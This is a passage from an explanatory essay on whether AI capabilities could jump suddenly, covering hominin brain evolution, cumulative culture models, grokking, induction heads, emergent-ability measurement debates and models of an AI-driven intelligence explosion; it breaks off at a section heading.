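Fossil skulls show no sudden jump in brain size. Average brain volume was about 450 cubic centimeters in *Australopithecus afarensis* about three million years ago, a little over 600 in *Homo habilis*, around 850 in early *Homo erectus*, and is about 1,350 in people today. It tripled in roughly 120,000 generations, growing by an average of less than a hundredth of a cubic centimeter per generation. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel et al., 2024) found that brains grew gradually within species, relative to body size, rather than leaping from one species to the next. The growth was faster in more recent species, which fits Yudkowsky's description of a slightly accelerating curve.

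The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for what might be special about the human brain. She and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in small samples to estimate the total. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) she reports an average of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The total is close to what one would expect of any primate with a brain as heavy as ours. Rodents' neurons get larger as their brains do, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to hold as many. Her group estimates that a chimpanzee has around 28 billion neurons, a third of the human number.

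These counts support the view that humans have a scaled-up primate brain, but they do not show that scale explains what humans can do. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. The timing of farming is also hard to explain by scale alone. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and had a brain of roughly modern size from early on, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96 percent of the species' history had passed.

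### The same tests for toddlers and apes

If individual human brains are far better general problem-solvers than ape brains, the difference might show before schooling has had much effect. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantity and cause, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. The social tasks included copying a solution an adult had just demonstrated, following someone's gaze, and working out what someone was trying to do.

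On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and orangutans 59 percent. The chimpanzees did much better than the children with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 percent, roughly twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved particular skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows.

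The experiment has weaknesses. Humans ran all the tests, so only the children were tested by their own species. When Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to baboons and macaques, the monkeys did about as well as the apes, so the battery may be too coarse to detect real differences in physical reasoning. And a child of two and a half still has a lot of developing to do. Still, the results count against the idea that humans start out with a large lead in everything.

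### Skills that outlive their inventors

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the human advantage to cumulative culture, the store of techniques that each generation inherits and adds to. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior in 1861, ate a fern called nardoo without preparing it as the local Yandruwandha did, and wasted away. They were as intelligent as anyone else, but they didn't know the preparation method, which nobody could easily have invented on the spot.

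A simple model shows how much can depend on keeping such recipes. Suppose a group keeps a share *p* of its skills from one generation to the next and invents *a* new skills each generation. If it has *S* skills now, the next generation will have *pS* + *a*. The total stops changing when losses equal inventions, or (1 − *p*)*S* = *a*, so it settles at *a*/(1 − *p*).

| Share kept (*p*) | Level at which skills settle | Generations to get halfway there |
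|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*a* | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10*a* | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20*a* | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100*a* | 69 |

Improving copying from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8*a* skills. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90*a*, although nobody in the group has become more inventive. An archaeologist who saw only the tools might infer that the brain had suddenly improved, when in fact copying had improved slightly and steadily. The formula has the same form as the magnet's response to a weak field.

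The results also take a long time to appear. If a group with 10*a* skills went from 0.9 to 0.99 overnight, it would have 10.9*a* after one generation and about 19*a* after ten. It would take about 1,700 years to get halfway to its new level. In this model, the steepness of a rise in skills is therefore not a reliable sign of whether its cause was sudden or smooth.

A group can retain more skills by having more learners as well as by having better ones. Suppose each learner has an even chance of picking up a skill, and the group loses the skill only if every learner fails. With one learner per skill, the chance *p* that the group keeps it is 0.5, and the group settles at 2*a* skills. With three learners, *p* is 0.875 and the total is 8*a*. With seven, *p* is 0.992 and the total is 128*a*. Henrich argued in 2004 that having too few learners led to the loss of skills in Tasmania, where a few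 thousand people, cut off by rising seas, gave up bone tools and fishing. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute the general claim that population size explains such changes, and the Tasmanians may have had less use for some of the tools.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-Up of Cumulative Culture*, simulated groups that could invent, refine, combine and lose skills. Copying skills slightly more accurately was enough to start a lasting build-up of skills. Combining old skills mattered less than accuracy but more than inventing new ones from scratch. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites this work as a reason to think culture becomes useful abruptly as a species makes fewer copying errors.

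In a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a jump for each skill need not produce a jump in the total. This holds in the model. If half of all new skills are easy, with *p* at 0.99, and half are hard, with *p* at 0.5, the group's total settles at 51*a*. Raising *p* to 0.9 for the hard skills makes them five times as common but lifts the total only to 55*a*, though the hard skills may be the ones that matter.

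So far the model has no threshold short of perfect copying. It gets one if existing skills help people to invent more. If each skill leads to an average of *b* new ones per generation, the next total is (*p* + *b*)*S* + *a*. The total still settles if *p* + *b* is less than 1, but grows without limit if it is more than 1. With *p* at 0.95, a group with a *b* of 0.04 has a ceiling of 100*a* skills, while a group with a *b* of 0.06 has no ceiling. Starting from nothing, the two groups would have 9.6*a* and 10.5*a* skills after ten generations, and people living in them would find it hard to tell which group had a ceiling.

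This is closer to a phase transition than anything seen in fossil skulls. It has a measurable quantity, a driver and a critical value, though it leads to growth without limit rather than a stable new state. It also fits the long delay between the appearance of modern brains and the start of farming better than brain size does, although nobody has measured *p* or *b* for any prehistoric group.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes do not acquire it when humans offer it to them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua never learned to speak. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time their son was imitating her food calls. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear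 algebra in a million years. Something in the individual brain had to change before culture could build up, though on the cultural account that change could have been small.

### From apes to machines

Machines will not repeat this particular step. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and humans gained enormously when they found a way to pass more of it on. AI developers never had to overcome that loss, because software can be copied without error and language models learn from a large part of what humans have written. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, similarly argues that the human jump had causes specific to biological evolution.

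Yudkowsky had considered the objection that knowledge-sharing was a one-time gain. He replied that humans may be only 1 percent of the way across the threshold, since they can't hand over complete skills or make thousands of copies of Einstein, as AI systems might. He also gave the counterargument that the first 1 percent of sharing may be worth more than the other 99. In the model, perfect copying removes the ceiling, but the total then rises by only *a* per generation unless existing skills speed up invention. How much AI systems would gain from better sharing therefore depends on how well they can invent, which can't be inferred from the history of apes.

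The growth of the brain is also a poor guide to the effect of adding hardware. AI Impacts is a research group that finds large jumps rare in technology generally. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they approached human-level AI. It also questions whether humans owe their success to superior individuals rather than superior groups.

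Humans also know of only one case, and they could not have observed any other outcome, because nobody would be there to notice on a planet where apes never took this step. So the fact that evolution produced humans does not show that the step was easy or likely, which weakens the inference that AI developers will probably come across something similar.

The case does show that great differences in ability can follow from small differences in design, without a hundredfold increase in brain size. It is less clear whether developers would see such a difference coming. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons* (1969). It also questions the contrast between evolution and engineering on which Christiano's reply depends. Developers want useful systems, but they often train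 a network on something easier to measure. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text and hoped that other skills would follow. Those skills are by-products, much as mathematics was a by-product of selection among hominids, and they could arrive just as unevenly. Researchers can at least train a series of increasingly large neural networks and test each one.

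## Abilities that appear suddenly in neural networks

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Although each step is small, some abilities appear abruptly, and machine-learning researchers often call these changes phase transitions. Some charts of these changes follow one network through training, and others compare finished networks of increasing size. A jump on one kind of chart doesn't imply a jump on the other.

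### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network was trained on half of the table. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps the network answered almost perfectly on that half, but only by memorizing the answers. On the other half it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it reached near-perfect accuracy at close to a million. Power and colleagues called this late generalization "grokking".

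The chart's logarithmic time axis makes the change look more sudden than it was. The rise between 100,000 and a million steps spans nine-tenths of the training but appears as a narrow strip at the right of the chart.

The delay also depended on the amount of data. On another task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, cutting the share from 30 percent to 25 would make the delay five to eight times as long. With much more data, the network improved on seen and unseen examples almost together. The share of data is therefore a better candidate for a control parameter than training time, which only measures when the change happens.

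*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network, which learned to add modulo 113 by turning addition into rotation.

1. It gives each number a position on a circle, so that going all the way round brings it back to 0.
2. To add *b* to *a*, it starts at *a* and turns by the angle that belongs to *b*.
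3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c* and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1, its highest value, only if *c* is correct.

The right answer has a cosine of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, so one circle barely separates them. The network uses five circles, and the numbers go around each at a different rate, so an answer that is nearly right on one is usually far off on another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

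Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth. They tested how well the rotations worked alone by deleting everything except the five rates from the network's output, and how much the network still relied on memory by deleting only those five. The network memorized the training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation mechanism gradually took over on those examples, while the loss on unseen ones stayed flat. The sudden improvement on unseen examples came only after that, when weight decay, a steady pressure toward small weights during training, removed the memorized answers that had been masking the mechanism.

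So the mechanism grew gradually and the jump came late, but the growth was not perfectly even. The measure of how well the rotations work alone bends when grokking begins, and calculating it requires knowing which five rates the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since traced the choice of rates to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features come to dominate because their random starting values happened to favor them.

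Networks can learn the task without the long delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) removed the delay from arithmetic and produced it in networks that learn from images, language and molecules. The paper explains the delay by the overall size of the weights: large weights can fit the training examples, but only weights of a moderate size generalize, and weights that start too large may take a long time to shrink. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking even in linear regression, the ordinary method of fitting a straight line to data.

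### Induction heads

A second well-studied jump occurs in language models. These models learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Most are transformers, layered networks whose "attention heads" let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a pair of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose the name "Alma Fenwick" appears in a text, and "Alma" appears again later. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so "Fenwick" is marked as following "Alma". A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this mark to find "Fenwick" and make it a likelier prediction. This works even for a name that never occurred in training.

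Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. In language models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). This change produced a visible bump in the loss. When the researchers altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models is only correlational.

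The change is probably sudden because neither head helps much with this task until the other is in place, so training does little to strengthen either one alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same pattern in a simpler task, where the loss fell abruptly to almost zero as the pair formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that in a stripped-down transformer, the wait before the change grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait.

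### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares finished models of different sizes by plotting their published test scores against the computing power used to train them. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On the charts, scores stay near the level of guessing up to a certain scale and then climb well above it, which the paper describes as a phase transition.

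One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which used a similar design and about eight times as much computing power, later succeeded.

These charts had few data points. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results for three-digit addition in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights scored 1 percent, 8 percent and 80 percent. There was no model between the last two, which differ thirteenfold in size, so the same three points would also fit a steady climb.

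Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a more general explanation. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer of *L* tokens is wholly right with probability *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. For an answer of 20 tokens this gives:

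| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

A researcher who marks whole answers would see an ability appear from almost nothing, even though counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs would show steady improvement. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

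"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way models are scored, using GPT-3's arithmetic. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they used many more questions, even the small models scored above zero. A model that gets 1 percent of answers right will more often than not score zero on a test of 50 questions, so a short test can hide an ability that is already there. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks by scoring them with a cutoff.

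### What the choice of measure leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and their argument does not explain several kinds of jump. The clearest examples are grokking and induction heads, where the loss itself changes abruptly even though it measures partial progress.

Some tasks also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task of looking up information in several stages, which a transformer can do only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. Measuring performance differently cannot remove this limit. But layers come in whole numbers and the task was designed to need them, so the result shows that real thresholds are possible but doesn't establish that they are common in ordinary tasks.

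It is harder to say how many of the published jumps would remain under a different measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, put the figure at 8 percent of the BIG-Bench tests with sharp jumps, citing Schaeffer and colleagues. That seems to be a misreading, because Schaeffer and colleagues counted which measures the jumps appeared under and did not show that the remaining 8 percent would still appear if the measure changed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) treat the question as unsettled in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

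All-or-nothing measures can also be the right ones. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run, even if the model is improving smoothly. Wei and colleagues had noticed that the loss on some tasks improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### Why identical training runs differ

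Most charts of ability against model size show one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. In more recent work, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size, identical except for random choices such as their starting weights. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not.

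As networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent is enough to change the most common result from failure to success. A chart with one run per size can show a sharp jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues also found a true threshold, but it was lower than a chart with one run per model size would suggest. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. This split between runs resembles a magnet below its critical temperature, where small differences decide whether the magnetization settles up or down.

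The same split appeared in an existing language model with half a billion weights. Zhao and colleagues randomized part of it in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of runs gave almost no valid answers, while the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring method did not create it. A model three times as large learned to answer in every run. However, the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format of the test, which is a modest ability. Nobody has repeated the experiment by training frontier models from scratch, so how much luck matters at their size is uncertain.

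*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a likely reason why chance affects when abilities appear. Abilities such as copying a string appeared abruptly at different times in different runs, each time as the model learned which parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers transplanted a learned attention pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more of the runs.

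### Percolation, and what "emergence" should mean

Other researchers have borrowed models such as percolation from statistical physics, which explains large-scale behavior by the interaction of many small parts. Percolation describes what happens when pairs of dots, out of a very large number, are joined at random. If the average dot has fewer than one link, only small clusters form. Above one link, a single large cluster contains a share *S* of all the dots, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*) and *c* is the average number of links per dot. As in the equation for magnetization, the unknown appears on both sides, and zero is always a solution. The large cluster contains about 18 percent of the dots at *c* = 1.1, 58 percent at 1.5 and 80 percent at 2. The chance that it connects two randomly chosen dots is *S*², or about 3, 34 and 64 percent at those values of *c*.

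*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this kind of model to transformers trained on an artificial language. Suppose the dots are concepts and each training example links two of them. An ability that depends on getting from any concept to any other would stay near zero until enough examples had accumulated, then improve quickly, even though each example added only one link. This would be a continuous transition driven by something countable, the number of examples. It is unknown whether ordinary text links concepts in this way.

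Krakauer and colleagues doubt that researchers should infer phases from test scores. They point out that temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines a large amount of interdependent text with billions of interdependent weights. In physics, emergence means that a system has organized itself so that a few large-scale quantities predict its behavior, as pressure and flow do for a fluid without anyone tracking its molecules. This doesn't require a sudden jump. A program that fails until someone writes its last line improves suddenly, but nothing has emerged in this sense.

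The network that adds modulo 113 is a good example of what the definition requires, because five rates of rotation describe the work of more than 200,000 weights. Researchers have few descriptions this good for large language models. The definition is useful for explaining an ability but not for warning that one is about to appear, because a dangerous ability would be just as dangerous if nobody had found its internal description.

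### Forecasting a jump

Researchers can now predict some jumps, at least in small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 transformers with identical settings and recorded when each formed the first of the two heads described above, the one that records the previous token. The runs acquired induction in almost exactly the same order as they formed this head, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15 percent of the training.

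Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which recording the previous token was useful in itself. In ten runs where the model could not acquire induction, the simple signal gave ten false alarms, while a stricter rule that combined signals from the mechanism gave none. The study is a single-author preprint on small models, and the method works only for abilities whose precursors are already known.

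Another approach is to train small models on the task itself. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Charlie Snell and others in 2024, which found that such training can make an ability appear in smaller models than usual. Researchers can therefore use it to predict what larger models will do without special training. But this approach also requires someone to name the ability beforehand, and writers who expect superintelligence to be inconceivable are mostly worried about abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

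### From one ability to general intelligence

General intelligence may grow smoothly even if individual abilities appear abruptly. Suppose a model's competence consists of 10,000 abilities, each with its own threshold of computing power, and the thresholds are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range. Each doubling of computing power then adds about 1,000 abilities. Every ability arrives in a jump, but each adds only 0.01% of the total, so overall competence appears to rise smoothly.

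According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Eric Michaud and others suggested in 2023 that language consists of discrete subtasks, or "quanta", and that larger networks learn more of them. This would help to explain how particular abilities can jump while the overall loss falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues report that the loss falls smoothly as computing power grows by a factor of more than ten million.

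The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list look less scattered than this. Of the 22 they give as an amount of computation, 15 lie between 1.3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations, although the full range runs from 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The cluster probably reflects which models existed in 2022 rather than a general threshold, because researchers can record an ability only at the size of a model that somebody has trained. Nine of the 15 cases come from the largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

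Many abilities could still arrive together if they all lacked the same component. Induction heads are one example. They copy patterns from earlier text, which helps with almost any kind of text, so their arrival is visible in the overall loss. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues found that the average score rose well above guessing only in the largest models, which suggested that broad knowledge might need a certain scale. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump largely to models learning the multiple-choice format. If they are right, the lack of that one skill had held back scores in dozens of subjects.

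Jobs that need many abilities at once could also become possible for a model within a short period. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-token answer. If each job needs 20 abilities chosen at random, a model with 80 percent of all abilities could do about 1 percent of jobs, and a model with 99 percent could do 82 percent. The number of jobs a model can finish would therefore rise suddenly even if it gained the last abilities slowly. In practice people can supply the abilities a model lacks, which would make the rise more gradual until the model no longer needed help.

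Abilities could also reinforce one another, as spins do in iron. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for something like this, reusing a few ideas across many problems by analogy, and they doubt that language models have it. A model that acquired it might improve in many fields at once. None of these experiments shows most of a model's abilities reinforcing one another during training. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found comes early in training, in small models as well as large ones. Reinforcement could be stronger between one model and the next, if AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

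## AI that does AI research, and the point where feedback sustains itself

When AI does AI research, each round of improvement could make the next one larger or smaller. A nuclear reactor runs on the same kind of feedback, and it has an exact threshold. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium set among them, at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits each split causes.

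Below *k* = 1, the chain dies out. One split leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and the chain adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) splits, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously all the time, so Fermi's team could watch this total climb as they added layers to the pile, and they used it to predict which layer would bring *k* to 1. Above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially until something stops it.

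Richard Rhodes reports in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that the pile reached a multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006 and that its neutrons then doubled every two minutes. The two figures roughly agree. At 1.0006, the neutron count takes 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons get from one split to the next in about a thousandth of a second, but 0.65 percent of neutrons emerge late, by an average of about 13 seconds, which raises the average generation to a little under a tenth of a second. The count should therefore double in around a minute and a half. Without the late neutrons, it would have doubled in about one second. The multiplication factor determines whether the reaction grows, and the length of a generation has a large effect on how fast.

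The pile's neutron count kept rising smoothly as *k* passed 1, with no jump in power. The pile was producing about half a watt when Fermi shut it down.

### From neutrons to research

I. J. Good thought that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Whether they would depends on what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify these returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume the supply of computer chips stays fixed, so AI can improve only through software, such as better training methods.

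Their key quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A threshold follows from *r* in four steps.

1. Let *R* be all the research effort so far and *S* the software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. By the definition of *r*, *S* grows as *R*^*r*. At *r* = 2, doubling the accumulated effort quadruples efficiency.
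2. Calculus turns this into a rate: d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*) × *E*. Here *E* is the research effort per month and *c* is a constant.
3. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling *S* doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. *E* is then proportional to *S*.
4. Putting that in and dividing by *S* shows that the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).

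At *r* = 1 the power is zero, so the growth rate stays constant and software improves exponentially. As software improves, the growth rate falls if *r* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, each later one takes 19 percent longer than the one before at *r* = 0.8 and 11 percent less time at *r* = 1.2. At *r* = 1.2 the doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 55 months. The table shows how many times better the software would be.

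| Months since full automation | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 9.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 36 | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| 48 | 40 | 256 | 240,000 |

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same threshold with an example in which AI systems write research papers. One system writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it needs six, they take three months, and progress slows. The pace stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

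The derivation leaves a lot out. It assumes that AI systems do every part of the research, that the research requires no experiments, that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, that *r* stays the same, and that every improvement takes effect at once. It also assumes that the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent, which is why the philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of model a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He regards it as a possible lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence.

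### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI systems do all the research. If effort grows steadily, *S* grows *r* times as fast as effort, so *r* is the growth rate of *S* divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28 percent a year across many kinds of algorithm working on large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They consider this figure very rough. Most of their other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI.

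| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson adjust these upward because they mostly measure the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance and don't count new abilities. Their best guess is about 1 to 4 under historical conditions. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. The final range includes both values at which the feedback loop dies out and values at which it accelerates.

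More recent data have not settled the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take *r* to be about 1, because the efficiency of training language models has roughly tripled each year, as have the numbers of researchers and chips. But they also list estimates of software progress ranging from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale to 10 times a year for the whole process. If inputs tripled each year, those figures imply an *r* between 0.8 and 2.1.

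The published values are therefore too imprecise to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Early progress would also look similar on both sides. In the first table, software is 3.6 times better after a year below the threshold and 4.4 times better above it. Even a loop below the threshold can move quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson expect that the first AI systems able to do all the research would supply the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year at *r* = 0.7. At *r* = 3, the next four doublings would take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days.

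### Experiments need chips

AI researchers learn what works largely by training models, and thinking harder can only partly replace that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of released models.

The threshold rises when the derivation includes the computing power that experiments need. Suppose effort depends equally on research labor and computing power, so that four times the labor with the same chips yields only twice the effort. The growth rate then varies as *S*^(1/2 − 1/*r*), and *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If labor counts for a third, *r* has to exceed 3. A third may be realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about that share of the cost of developing models, and a company that spends sensibly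 divides its money according to what each input contributes. If extra labor is useless without extra chips, no value of *r* is high enough for progress to accelerate.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If the computing power needed for every useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, the same chips could run proportionally more experiments, and the threshold would return to 1. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that they often are. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that training methods have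 improved faster at large scale than at small scale. If the best new ideas help only in larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run short of ideas it could use. However, researchers may have found such ideas simply because they expected to have more chips every year.

Holding the number of chips fixed is also artificial. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds a loop in which AI improves chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips and data. Together, these loops could push the process over its threshold when software alone would fall short. They would be slower because they require building factories and data centers.

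### The work that AI can't do

Until AI can do every part of the research, the remaining human work limits how much faster the research can go. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent, so automating the last few percent adds more speed than automating everything before them.

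In this simple case, the feedback also stops before automation is complete. Once the automated work takes no time, better AI can't make it any quicker, so the overall speed-up in research stays fixed. Suppose *r* is 1, software would otherwise have doubled in six months, and AI makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 18 days. But each further doubling requires as much effort as everything before it, so the next three take about 37, 73 and 146 days, and the fifth takes longer than the original six months. Software would still be 16 times better after nine months. Real research is more flexible, because a laboratory can often find a method that needs less of whatever it lacks.

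AI may also help with some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. Even if AI reduced the second process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. They call gains that level off in this way "growth spurts" and expect AI to cause some, because it improves fastest where success is easy to check. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new model design is any good can take an expensive training run.

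*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a broader objection. It accepts that models will become central to developing their successors, but predicts that duplicated work and other friction will grow with the number of AI agents on a problem, making progress "more linear than exponential." The framework can account for this friction as a smaller gain from adding researchers. How much smaller is an empirical question, and the prediction of linear progress is only as strong as the evidence on it.

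A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy questions the form of the equation, suggesting that designing machines may be like playing chess, where each addition of computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. If the rate of improvement grows only as the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after a time *T* grows roughly as *T* × log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. The post can't show that machine design works like this, but it does show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues, in a survey of possible obstacles, also note that AI's contributions to optimizing software may quickly meet diminishing returns.

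### Why the formula's infinity may never arrive

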